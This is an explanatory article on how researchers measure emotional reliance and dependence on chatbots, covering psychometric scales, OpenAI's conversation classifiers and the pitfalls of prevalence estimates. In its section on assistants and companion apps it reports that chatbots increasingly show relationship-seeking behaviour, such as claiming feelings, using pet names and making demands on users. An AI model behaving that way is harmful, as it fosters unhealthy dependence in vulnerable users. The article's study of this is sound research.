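# Measuring emotional reliance and dependence on conversational AI

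## What emotional reliance on a chatbot means

Emotional reliance on conversational AI is the habit of turning to a chatbot for comfort, validation or company. The chatbots discussed here run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text how to continue a conversation. Most people use them for practical tasks. Some also talk to them about a divorce or a bad night, and a smaller number come to feel that they cannot do without them. Psychologists, AI developers and government institutes are trying to measure that smaller group and find out whether the chatbots' behaviour contributes to their dependence.

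Researchers use the terms for harmful AI use inconsistently. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and found "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" used almost interchangeably. One 2025 paper treats AI dependency as a form of behavioural addiction, while another from that year holds that dependence is generally less severe than addiction. A further study has "reliance" as its stated subject but is actually about emotional bonding. The reviewers distinguished compulsive use, emotional dependence and cognitive overreliance, which means letting the AI do one's thinking. Cognitive overreliance is largely a separate subject from emotional reliance, since a student who cannot write an essay without ChatGPT may have no feelings about it.

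### Four terms and one user

Suppose Colin, a bookkeeper who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets, tells it one evening that he is dreading a custody hearing, and it replies kindly. That exchange is *affective use*, a conversation with emotional content, whether or not the user is dependent on the chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) defines the term by motive, as use that arises from emotional needs such as seeking empathy or managing a mood. It uses a separate term, *affective cue*, for a sign of emotion in a single exchange, such as an affectionate phrase. A researcher can see these cues in a transcript but has to guess at the user's motives.

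Colin comes back to the chatbot on other bad evenings. He now turns to it for comfort, as he does to his sister. This is *emotional reliance*, much as people rely on diaries and dogs, and it may be harmless or harmful.

By spring Colin feels that he needs ChatGPT, and when it goes down one Sunday he is anxious until it returns. His reliance has become *emotional dependence*, in which a person feels a need for the chatbot and distress without it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) centre their definition on the same two elements in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Other definitions are stricter. The one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of AI risks, includes craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and self-deception. Much of this language comes from psychologists' work on human couples, and some of it fits chatbots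 less well than the rest. For example, Colin could be miserable every time the service fails without submitting to anything.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rate attachment, dependency and deference to the AI as an authority on separate scales, each running from none to severe. A user who feels that the AI understands them better than anyone scores as moderately attached. Moderate dependency requires trouble functioning without the AI and distress when it is unavailable. Rating these separately seems better than combining them, since it lets a researcher record that a user is fond of the AI but would cope well without it.

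*Problematic use* is use that is compulsive or crowds out other parts of life, as scored by a questionnaire. Colin now opens the app without meaning to and stays up using it until two in the morning. He hands in work late and has stopped going to football.

Colin's story can be read as a series of increasingly severe stages. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, arranges the terms that way, in a pyramid with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top, but notes that no psychiatric manual recognises any of these as a disorder. The pyramid is hard to apply because compulsive use and emotional need can occur separately. One person may open a chatbot compulsively, as people check their phones, and feel nothing for it, while another may need twenty minutes with it every night and otherwise sleep, work and see friends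 as before.

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, the "dependent" group had a median answer of 2 on a four-point scale to an item about opening chatbots unintentionally, compared with 1 for everyone else. Both groups had a median of 1, the lowest possible answer, on an item about feeling "an unbearable emptiness" when a chatbot becomes distant. The correlations for these items were not statistically significant, so the figures show only that one complaint can occur without the other.

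### Assistants and companion apps

Colin's chatbot is a general-purpose assistant, intended by its developer for many tasks, while companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are designed to provide friendship, romance or role-play. Replika users start out wanting a companion, but Colin wanted help with a spreadsheet, and his use gradually became more personal. Dagnino and colleagues note that people who take up AI for practical purposes may become emotionally engaged gradually and without realizing it.

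The products differ too. Early companion chatbots tended to offer unconditional validation, and Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika in which dependent users believed the chatbot had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after. A spreadsheet assistant is less likely to invite that sense of responsibility. Fang and colleagues also cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with chatbots like ChatGPT.

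General-purpose assistants reach far more people than companion apps do. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. General-purpose AI accounted for 68%, and purpose-built companions for 5%. The two kinds of product are also becoming more alike. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found a rise in relationship-seeking, which is chatbot behaviour that builds a bond, such as claiming to have feelings, self-disclosure and showing signs of personal investment in the user.

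Researchers had described strong attachments to Replika before the current wave of language models, and developers of assistants addressed the issue later. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety document of August 2024 for a model with a humanlike voice, raised the concern early. Testers had used the language of shared bonds with the model ("This is our last day together"). OpenAI judged these cases benign and said lonely people might benefit, but it also recognized that users might come to need other people less, and promised further study. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) presented an analysis of real usage and a randomized trial, both conducted with the MIT Media Lab. Outside pressure was also growing. Kirk and colleagues point to lawsuits over the deaths of young users and to the practice of training models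 on users' momentary approval. After launching GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among the new model's improvements in *Helping people when they need it most*. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that emotional reliance would join suicide and self-harm in the baseline safety tests for future models. It uses the phrase more narrowly than everyday speech does, to mean exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. As OpenAI describes it in an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the test checks whether the model's replies break company policy on unhealthy dependence, so a good score does not show how users are doing.

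### Wanting, liking and heavy use

Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it, and a person can have one without the other. So if Colin talks to ChatGPT every night, he doesn't necessarily enjoy it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recount how they arrived at this distinction. Most scientists in the 1980s believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. But rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant regions still licked their lips normally when an experimenter put something sweet in their mouths, which showed that they still liked it, even though they no longer wanted food enough to get it themselves.

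The theory that followed, first published in 1993, describes the opposite pattern. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive to anything associated with the drug, so wanting grows with each exposure while liking stays flat or falls. Robinson and Berridge cite an experiment in which cocaine users kept pressing one of two buttons for a dose too weak to feel, while insisting that they were sampling both equally and that both gave a placebo.

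Kirk and colleagues applied the distinction between liking and wanting to chatbots. They measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the AI had been. They measured wanting mainly by separation distress, the sadness people felt when conversations ended. Someone whose liking and wanting rise together is enjoying something new. Someone who likes the chatbot more without wanting it more is, in their terms, healthily satiated. The pattern that causes concern is wanting the chatbot more while liking it less.

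The analogy has limits. That study did not measure dopamine, and a question about sadness would not detect wanting in Robinson and Berridge's sense, which can operate without any conscious desire. Novelty also fades as attachment grows in a good marriage. Kirk and colleagues concede this, so they also looked at whether people felt better understood over the weeks and whether their health improved.

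Under this distinction, hours of use are not enough to establish dependence. Colin spends four hours a day using the chatbot for spreadsheets, his heaviest use, but he would readily replace it with better accounting software. Some people talk to a chatbot a great deal because it helps them. Fang and colleagues draw a parallel with online gaming, where one study found that intensely involved players did better psychologically than lonely players who played more casually. Vasiliu likewise separates frequent use that serves a person well from use marked by loss of control or impairment, and warns against treating the former as an illness. The lowest level of the dependency scale used by Sharma and colleagues describes someone who functions normally without access, and does not mention hours. How Colin responds when he cannot use the chatbot is better evidence of dependence than how long he spends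 on it.

### Who chooses to talk to a chatbot

If a survey finds that heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users, the chatbots may have made them lonely by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. But lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot, or another event, such as a divorce, may have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. The survey results would look the same in each case, a problem researchers call self-selection.

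Random assignment keeps people from choosing which chatbot they use, so lonely and sociable people are split roughly evenly between a warm chatbot and a cool one, as are people who differ in ways nobody measured. If the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the difference between the chatbots caused it.

In ordinary ChatGPT use, Phang and colleagues found that most of their automated tests flagged emotional content three to ten times as often in spoken conversations as in typed ones. But when they randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear sign that voice made conversations more emotional. They attribute the difference in ordinary use to people who want emotional contact choosing to speak. That is probably right, though participants in the trial averaged only about five minutes a day, and voice might have a stronger effect on people who seek it out.

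In the trial that Fang and colleagues describe in full, random assignment determined whether 981 people typed or spoke and what kind of topic they discussed. Participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum. Those who talked longer ended the four weeks lonelier, but this finding, probably the study's most quoted, is a correlation. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as a break-up in week two that increased both loneliness and chatting. There was also some self-selection, as people with less active social lives at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one). Since every participant had a chatbot, the small overall fall in loneliness could be due to the holidays or the season.

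### What each kind of evidence can answer

Phang and colleagues ran a usage analysis and a trial side by side because each method makes up for weaknesses in the other. Usage data are plentiful and come from natural conversations, but OpenAI knows little about the users' lives. In a trial, researchers can collect that background and control the conditions, but they ask people to hold conversations they might never have chosen. Other methods involve similar trade-offs.

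| Evidence | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Do users feel a need for the chatbot, or lose control of their use? | People misjudge their own state, or hide it |
| Conversation logs | How common are emotional exchanges in ordinary use, and who has them? | Researchers see the words and little of the life around them |
| Companion-app data | How do people behave with a chatbot they sought out for company? | Findings may not carry over to assistants |
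| Randomized trials | Does a given voice, topic or degree of warmth change how users fare? | Trials are short, and assigned talk differs from chosen talk |
| Surveys over months | Does loneliness come before heavier use or after it? | Events between surveys can drive both |
| Outages, updates and retired models | What do users feel and do when the chatbot changes or disappears? | The users who speak up may be unusual |

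## Questionnaires that score dependence

The most direct way to find out whether people feel they need a chatbot is to ask them. Most researchers do this with a *scale*, a list of statements, or *items*, such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots". People rate how much they agree with each item, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 or 5 (strongly agree), and researchers add up or average the ratings to get a score.

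Many of the items were first written for questionnaires on other subjects. Dagnino and colleagues traced the scales in the studies they reviewed and found some adapted from older scales for smartphones, social media and computers. A study of Replika took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

### Items about craving

Sirvent-Ruiz (2022) developed the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) for dependence on other people. It is based on the view that some dependence on a loved one is normal and becomes pathological only when it causes excessive suffering to the person or those close to them. Some items measure *submission* (giving way to the other person), and the rest measure *craving* (an urgent need for the other person that comes with disturbing states of mind). The 762 people in the validation study were a clinical group of 212 with emotional dependence, 272 with addictions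 but no emotional dependence, and 278 from the general population. Developers of the chatbot scales described below mostly tested them on adolescents and adult volunteers, so they had no such clinical group for comparison.

Fang and colleagues left out submission, which fits chatbots poorly, and reworded the craving items to refer to a chatbot. The craving items can still be awkward with a chatbot in the partner's place, as the wording in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* shows. It is unclear what a respondent should picture when an item mentions a chatbot distancing itself, as a partner might. Another item, "I sincerely believe that I need AI chatbots more than others", could mean that the respondent needs chatbots more than other people do or, much more worryingly, that the respondent needs chatbots more than they need other people.

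For *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, researchers adapted craving items more thoroughly by rewriting those that still sounded romantic and asking five experts to judge each item for relevance and clarity. Agreement ranged from 0.80 to 1.00, so at least four of the five experts approved of each item. This is good evidence that teenagers will understand the questions, but it doesn't show that a teenager who agrees with them is unwell.

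### Items about lost control

Yu, Chen and Yang published the eleven-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS) in 2024 and modelled it on Internet Gaming Disorder, which the American psychiatric manual lists as a condition needing further study. The items include opening a chatbot without meaning to, putting off necessary tasks, losing sleep and hiding how much one uses it from family or friends. According to Vasiliu, the original sample of 1,040 Taiwanese adults gave similar answers when retested. Scores rose with time spent on ChatGPT and with depression, and men scored higher than women.

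Fang and colleagues used the PCUS alongside the craving items, so that they could record compulsive use and emotional need separately.

### Items about comfort and attachment

Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, present a five-item scale meant to separate emotional dependence from practical use and time spent. They tested it on 5,855 Chinese adolescents. A longer summary of the work, *Emotional dependence on AI chatbots*, describes what the scale measures as a tendency to rely on chatbots for comfort, emotional relief and a sense of being understood. That is closer to emotional reliance than to dependence, because the description does not mention distress when the chatbot is unavailable. A girl who writes to a chatbot after every quarrel with her mother might score high but hardly mind losing access to it.

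Other researchers have used attachment theory, which was first developed to explain how infants rely on their parents for comfort when frightened and as a secure base from which to explore. Cheng and Yu developed a 15-item scale that covers emotional support, separation distress and the chatbot's role as a secure base. People with an anxious attachment style scored higher, and people who tend to avoid closeness scored lower.

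Yang and Oshio, psychologists at Waseda University in Tokyo, published a scale in 2025 that measures anxiety and avoidance towards the AI itself. Anxiety means wanting emotional reassurance from the AI and fearing that its response will fall short, while avoidance means discomfort with getting emotionally close to it. Avoidance is harder to interpret. It may be a sign of trouble in a marriage, but many people keep their distance from ChatGPT because it is software.

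Fang and colleagues added two older scales because a dependence score covers little of the rest of a person's life. The eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale (ULS-8) measures how isolated people feel, from 1 to 4. The six-item Lubben Social Network Scale (LSNS-6) measures the amount and quality of their contact with family and friends, from 0 to 5. Researchers need both because how lonely people feel doesn't always match how much contact they have. For example, a widower with daily visitors may still be lonely.

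### Two people with the same total

Suppose Colin and Nadia both fill in six items modelled on the PCUS. Colin is the bookkeeper who stays up with ChatGPT until two in the morning. Nadia is a nurse who spends her Sunday afternoons discussing the novel she is writing with a chatbot. She thinks about these conversations all week, and she relied heavily on the chatbot when her mother was ill. She sleeps well and sees her friends as often as she ever did.

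| Item (1 = strongly disagree, 4 = strongly agree) | Colin | Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts about the chatbot stay on my mind | 1 | 4 |
| I get fully absorbed when I use it | 2 | 4 |
| I turn to it when I feel helpless or anxious | 3 | 4 |
| Because of it I put off things I have to do | 3 | 2 |
| I lose sleep because of it | 4 | 1 |
| I have lost interest in things I used to enjoy | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** |

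Colin gets 10 of his 16 points from the last three items, which describe damage to his life. Nadia gets 12 of hers from the first three, and the first two of those would also fit anyone excited about a new hobby. A researcher who sees only the totals would treat the two as equally affected. Dagnino and colleagues recommend that new scales measure the amount of use separately from impairment and distress, which would give Colin and Nadia quite different results.

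### Reliability and structure

A reliable scale gives steady results. One sign of this is that people get similar scores when they answer again some weeks later. Another is that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. The usual measure of this second kind of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. If a scale has *k* items and the average correlation between any two of them is *r*, then in its simplest form

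alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The five-item scale from Wei and colleagues has an alpha of 0.89, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.62. A Turkish version of the PCUS has a slightly higher alpha, 0.91, but it has eleven items, so the implied average correlation is only about 0.48. For the same average correlation, a longer scale has a higher alpha, so alpha is a poor way to compare scales of different lengths. A high alpha also does not show that a scale measures the right thing, since five rewordings of "I enjoy talking to it" would have a high alpha without measuring dependence.

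Developers use factor analysis to test how many things a scale measures. If answers about lost sleep and late work rise and fall together but are only weakly related to answers about fondness, the scale probably has at least two *factors*, and a single total will combine them. Developers usually look for a structure in one group of people, then check whether it holds in another. Wei and colleagues randomly split their sample in half. In the first half, they dropped one poorly performing item, and the remaining five formed a single factor that accounted for 69% of the variation in answers. The second half supported the same structure, which also held across boys and girls and across stages of schooling. This suggests that the items work similarly in each group.

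The evidence for the Turkish PCUS is weaker. *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (Tiring and İslamoğlu, 2026) used the same 301 people to look for a factor structure and to confirm it. Reusing a sample should make the fit look better, but it was still poor. The single-factor model scored 0.819 on one common index, where researchers usually want at least 0.90, and 0.178 on another, where values above 0.10 generally count as bad. Tiring and İslamoğlu nevertheless concluded that the scale was valid. Vasiliu reports good factor results for the Taiwanese original, so the translation or the sample may explain the poor fit. It is also possible that the eleven items measure several things, as they seem to with Colin and Nadia.

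### Validity

A scale is valid if it measures what its developers say it does, which is much harder to establish than reliability. The easiest check is whether its scores correlate with those from a questionnaire on a similar subject. Scores on the five-item scale had a correlation of 0.67 with a general measure of chatbot dependence, so the two share about 45% of their variation. That is reasonable for related but separate things, but it also means that a scale meant to isolate emotional dependence overlaps a good deal with a measure of general dependence.

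This kind of check depends on the quality of the other questionnaire. Tiring and İslamoğlu compared the Turkish PCUS with a five-item AI dependence scale and took the correlation as support for the PCUS. According to Dagnino and colleagues, the second scale covers, among other things, concern about performance, the need to maintain an up-to-date image and fear of personal obsolescence. A person could worry about all of these because of a bad year at work. The correlation might therefore partly reflect general anxiety about AI.

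Better evidence would come from sources other than questionnaires, such as interviews by clinicians who don't know people's scores, or records of sleep and missed work. Sirvent-Ruiz came closer to this by including a clinical group. But those patients' problems were with other people, and the finding may not hold when researchers reword the questions to be about a chatbot.

### Scores near the floor

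Most people disagree with most items on these questionnaires. In Fang and colleagues' ChatGPT trial, the average early score was 1.45 out of 5 for emotional dependence and 1.20 out of 4 for problematic use. The problematic-use scale has eleven items, so an average of 1.20 is a total of about 13, and the lowest possible total is 11. A person would score 13 by strongly disagreeing with nine items and mildly disagreeing with the other two.

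Low scores are good news if they mean most users are fine, but they make the scales harder to use in research. If most people already score near the bottom, a researcher testing a chatbot designed to reduce dependence will struggle to detect any improvement. Averages can also hide the people who most need attention. If 95 people out of 100 score 1 and the other five score 4, the average is 1.15. Slightly higher scores across the whole group could produce the same average.

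Papers also disagree about how many answer options the PCUS has. Fang and colleagues give its range as 1 to 5 in some places and 1 to 4 in another. Vasiliu describes four answer options and a maximum total of 55, but eleven items with four options can't add up to more than 44. Tiring and İslamoğlu say the original has four options and their Turkish version has five. Anyone comparing scores across studies first has to find out which version each team used.

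A score also means little to an individual without a *cut-off*, the point above which someone probably has a problem. A useful cut-off has to come from comparing scores with independently established harm, and few chatbot scales have one. If developers instead called the top 5% of scorers dependent, they would label 5% of any population dependent, however healthy it was.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

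*Always Want to Use it for Everything* compares scale answers with people's own accounts. The participants were 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. They wrote about what AI dependence meant to them, rated how dependent they felt and answered slightly reworded items from the ADS-9, the PCUS and other scales. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent, but the overall scores of these 74 were on the "disagree" side of every dependence measure. Their median answer to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1, the lowest possible, and their median answer to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 out of 4.

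The researchers concluded that the scales do not capture dependence as young adults experience it. Participants mostly described turning to a chatbot first for everything, saving effort, and handing over their learning and decisions. Many felt their abilities were fading as a result. One programmer described losing coding skills after starting to spend more time reviewing the chatbot's code than writing code. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for anything like companionship.

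Another explanation is that the emotional items worked properly. Most of these participants were describing cognitive overreliance, which should produce low scores for emotional dependence. The questionnaire may have encouraged this broader meaning with its example of people being "dependent" on glasses. But this can't be the whole explanation, because "I rely too much" is not an emotional item and it scored low too. Some participants also did describe emotional need, including one who felt obliged to talk to a chatbot to feel better when anxious.

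People who rated themselves as more dependent also tended to agree more strongly that they always need chatbots to be available (a correlation of 0.50). An item can therefore put people in roughly the right order even when half of those who call themselves dependent score below its midpoint, so it can be used to compare groups but not to decide who has a problem.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

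Dagnino and colleagues found that researchers often define dependence in one way and measure it in another. Eight of the studies in their review examined emotional dependence, but only three measured it with items about an emotional bond. The other five used the addiction approach. Conversely, one study treated dependence mainly as a behaviour, but its scale combined using ChatGPT involuntarily with thinking of it as "an intimate friend" and always preferring it for finding information. The last item could describe anyone who finds ChatGPT convenient.

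Items like that can make satisfied users appear to have a disorder. The generative AI dependence scale from Zhang, Leng and Xu gives higher scores to people who use AI more frequently, intend to use it more to improve their performance, or trust its information completely. Misplaced trust can cause problems, but it is different from discomfort at losing access, which the scale also includes. Dagnino and colleagues share Vasiliu's worry about treating useful habits as illness, and extend it to attachment, which they consider a problem only if it comes with impairment, loss of control or distress.

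They also think that addiction items miss some forms of reliance. Unlike a gambling machine, a chatbot can respond to a user's mood and appear to understand. Someone who has gradually come to prefer its company to that of friends may have no trouble putting it down and no need for ever-longer sessions. Questions about withdrawal and tolerance (needing more to get the same effect) would not detect this preference.

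A 2026 review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that the evidence established neither true attachment nor a distinct addiction. The scales are unlikely to settle the matter. If researchers take their items from a list of addiction symptoms, high scorers will look addicted whether or not they are. Attachment scales have the same weakness, because a person can agree that a chatbot is a source of security even if it doesn't do what a parent does for a frightened child. More convincing evidence of attachment would be that contact with the chatbot calms people under stress and leaves them readier to face whatever frightened them.

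Dagnino and colleagues are less dismissive. They cite studies in which users reported tolerance and withdrawal, and they think attachment theory helps explain why lonely or anxious people might turn to something that is always available and never judges them. Both points seem fair and are reasons to keep investigating attachment and addiction, but they don't justify diagnosing anyone with either.

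### Scales as early warning

People who develop these scales can reply that they need not wait for the argument over names to end. Wei and colleagues present their scale as suitable for screening as well as research. A screening questionnaire only has to identify people who may need further assessment, and low average scores are to be expected if most users are well. Borrowing from addiction research also gives investigators an established framework, as Dagnino and colleagues acknowledge. The case for using these scales now is strongest for children, since few adults would want to wait until pupils were failing at school before asking them about chatbots. In *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a scale on 19,484 Chinese pupils in grades 4 to 9 and noted that validated instruments for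 this group remain scarce.

Screening for something rare produces many false alarms. Suppose that 20 pupils in a school of 1,000 are dependent on a chatbot, and that a scale flags 80% of them along with 10% of everyone else. It would flag 16 dependent pupils and 98 others, so about six out of every seven flagged pupils would not be dependent. That may be acceptable if the next step is a quiet chat with a school counsellor, but much less so if the school tells parents that their child is addicted.

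An early warning also has to come before the harm. Wei and colleagues support their scale with evidence of its reliability, single-factor structure, consistency across groups and correlation with another questionnaire, but none of this shows what happens to high scorers later. Researchers could score pupils in September and check in June whether high scorers were sleeping worse, seeing less of their friends or falling further behind at school than lower-scoring pupils who had been doing equally well at the start.

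## Conversation logs from ChatGPT and Claude

Questionnaires record only what people are willing and able to say about themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic can also study the transcripts of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. Employees could not read millions of transcripts, and few users would want them to, so both companies use language models to read them. In these studies, a *classifier* is a language model prompted to judge whether a conversation shows some feature, such as a user seeking comfort. The researchers then work mainly with counts of the conversations that show each feature.

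### OpenAI's 25 classifiers

Phang and colleagues arranged their classifiers on two levels. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or potential dependence on the chatbot. Twenty narrower ones detect specific cues. Twelve of these apply to the user's messages and detect cues such as a remark that the chatbot is easier to talk to than friends. Six apply to the chatbot's messages and detect cues such as pet names and claims to be sentient. The other two apply to exchanges between user and chatbot, such as agreeing to call each other husband and wife.

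A narrow classifier runs only if a related broad one has already flagged the conversation. Otherwise its answer counts as "no". This saves much computing, since most conversations have little emotional content, but the narrow classifiers also miss anything the broad ones miss.

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that he is dreading a custody hearing and has nobody else to talk to. The broad classifiers for vulnerability and loneliness should flag this, and the narrow ones then check for specific behaviors, such as sharing a personal problem or seeking support. OpenAI's system keeps the labels and discards the text.

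The narrow classifier closest to emotional dependence looks for distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Its prompt gives frustration or anxiety during downtime as examples, but it also counts frustration when the chatbot fails to serve the user's purpose, so it could flag someone swearing at a broken spreadsheet formula. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples and treat the results as a rough description of how people use ChatGPT, not as reliable judgements of single conversations.

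### Heavy voice users and a random sample

The team ran these classifiers on over 3 million conversations, producing roughly 36 million classifications. In its announcement of the study, OpenAI cites nearly 40 million "interactions". This figure seems to refer to the classifications, and it makes the sample sound more than ten times larger than it was.

Everyone in the study used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk aloud with ChatGPT in real time. OpenAI had introduced it shortly before the study began in late 2024, and the researchers expected it to bring out more emotional use than typing. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, added any new ones to a group of heavy users, and followed them for the rest of the study. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users, so neither group includes people who only type.

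Heavy users triggered every classifier more often. Phang and colleagues give three examples of gaps that could exceed twofold, all concerning the chatbot's own messages: pet names, demands on the user, and statements that the chatbot wants something. A user who asks for pet names will usually get them, and researchers can't tell from the logs whether the user or the chatbot started it. The gaps therefore don't establish that affectionate or demanding messages from a chatbot keep people talking.

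A pop-up on the ChatGPT website also invited both groups to answer 11 questions, and 4,076 people did, including 1,743 heavy users. The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, though only a minority of either group agreed. Heavy users also expected to be slightly more upset if its voice or personality changed. People chose whether to respond, and the pop-up did not appear in the mobile app, where OpenAI had first launched the voice feature. These answers may therefore not be typical even of voice users.

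The survey is more useful as a check on the classifiers. About 400 people had both survey answers and enough English conversations to analyse. Those who called ChatGPT a friend set off the broad classifiers more often, as well as the narrow ones for affection, support-seeking and attributing human qualities to the chatbot. This is the study's best evidence that the classifiers detect something users would recognise in themselves. It is weaker evidence about dependence, since a person can consider ChatGPT a friend without depending on it.

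### The last tenth

Phang and colleagues narrowed the heavy users to the roughly 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each classifier, they calculated the share of each person's conversations that it flagged and ranked people by that share. On most classifiers, most people were at or near zero. Regular flags appeared only in the top tenth, where a small number of people had more than half of their conversations flagged.

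So even among people who talk to ChatGPT far more than most, frequent affective use is limited to a small group. That group may be larger than "the last tenth" suggests, because the researchers sorted users separately for each classifier. The people who most often seek support may not be the ones who most often hear pet names, so well over a tenth of users could be in the last tenth on at least one classifier.

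There is some evidence that these people had not set ChatGPT up to play a character. The researchers compared users who had written standing instructions for how ChatGPT should respond with users who had not, and the distributions were much the same.

### Three months of tracking

The study also followed the heavy users over about three months. For each day a person used ChatGPT, the researchers calculated the share of conversations that a given classifier flagged, then fitted a straight line through the daily shares. An upward slope means emotional content made up a growing share of that person's conversations. They did this only for people with at least 14 days of use, roughly half of the group.

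Most of the lines were flat or sloped downward, but a minority sloped upward. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in people's lives caused the rise, because OpenAI knows little about its users.

The flat and falling lines are mildly reassuring, because more of them should have risen if talking to ChatGPT steadily drew most heavy users into emotional reliance. But people entered the group on a day when they were among the service's heaviest voice users. For many, that day was probably unusual, and more ordinary days tend to follow unusual ones. The researchers also note that observing people only after they have become heavy users may bias the results. Any early rise would have happened before tracking started.

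The share of a person's conversations that seek comfort can also fall while the number of them rises. If Colin has four conversations a day and two are about the hearing, his share is 50%. A month later he has 20 a day and four are about the hearing, so his share has fallen to 20%, although he is turning to ChatGPT for comfort twice as often.

### Long conversations and false flags

In the basic version of the method, a narrow classifier checks each message, and one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of messages, and its mistakes are independent of each other. The chance that it wrongly flags a conversation of *n* messages is then

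1 − 0.99^*n*,

which is about 10% for 10 messages and 63% for 100. People who use ChatGPT most also tend to have longer conversations, so this error could make heavy users look more emotional than they are.

Phang and colleagues tried a correction. It gives a conversation credit for the chance that a random handful of its messages would include a flagged one. If the conversation has *N* messages, *m* of them flagged, and the handful is *K* messages, the score is

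1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With a handful of 10, a 50-message conversation with a single flag scores 0.2 instead of 1. (Conversations shorter than the handful keep their original score.) The researchers tested this on conversations from the four-week trial that they report alongside the platform study. The heaviest users' scores came down relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern survived.

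For the platform logs, the researchers saved computation by running the narrow classifier once on each whole conversation. This should prevent errors from accumulating message by message, though a long conversation still offers more chances for a false positive. Such errors might affect the exact size of the gap between heavy and ordinary users, but the finding that affective use is concentrated in a small group probably doesn't depend on them.

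### OpenAI's 0.15%

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". It also estimated that about 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show signs of possible psychosis or mania. Some people are in more than one of these groups. The platform study shows how affective use is distributed among heavy voice users but does not estimate how many users are emotionally attached to ChatGPT.

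*OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a Platformer column published that week, applied the percentage to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million people. It described them as developing a potentially unhealthy bond with a chatbot, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's wording.

OpenAI based its 0.15% estimate on a detailed guide to what healthy and concerning conversations look like. The guide follows OpenAI's narrow definition of emotional reliance, so in principle it should exclude people who merely enjoy chatting. Outside mental health experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions. Clinicians also rated the model's replies, and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. This agreement rate doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI identifies attached users, and OpenAI published no error rates with the estimate. It called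 the estimate initial and said it might change materially as its methods and users changed.

Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year, to show whether changes to the model had reduced the problem. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new figure for attachment. If the old percentage still holds, it would now mean about 1.35 million people, but there is no strong reason to assume that it does, because OpenAI had since trained the model to respond differently to such users.

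A weekly figure also doesn't show how long the attachment lasts. At one extreme, the same 1.2 million people might show these signs every week of the year. At the other, a new 1.2 million might show them each week, or about 62 million people over a year. Lasting dependence would look more like the first case, and OpenAI could find out which is closer to the truth by following the same accounts over time.

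### Finding 1,500 people in a million

The earlier school screening example assumed that 2% of pupils were dependent. At 0.15%, false alarms are a much bigger problem, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that it has to tolerate some.

Suppose that 1,500 of a million users are dependent. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
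|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not dependent | 4,993 | 993,507 | 998,500 |
| **Total** | **6,343** | **993,657** | **1,000,000** |

The classifier flags about 6,300 people, but only about one in five of them is dependent. A researcher who counted all of them as dependent would report a rate of 0.63%, four times the true rate.

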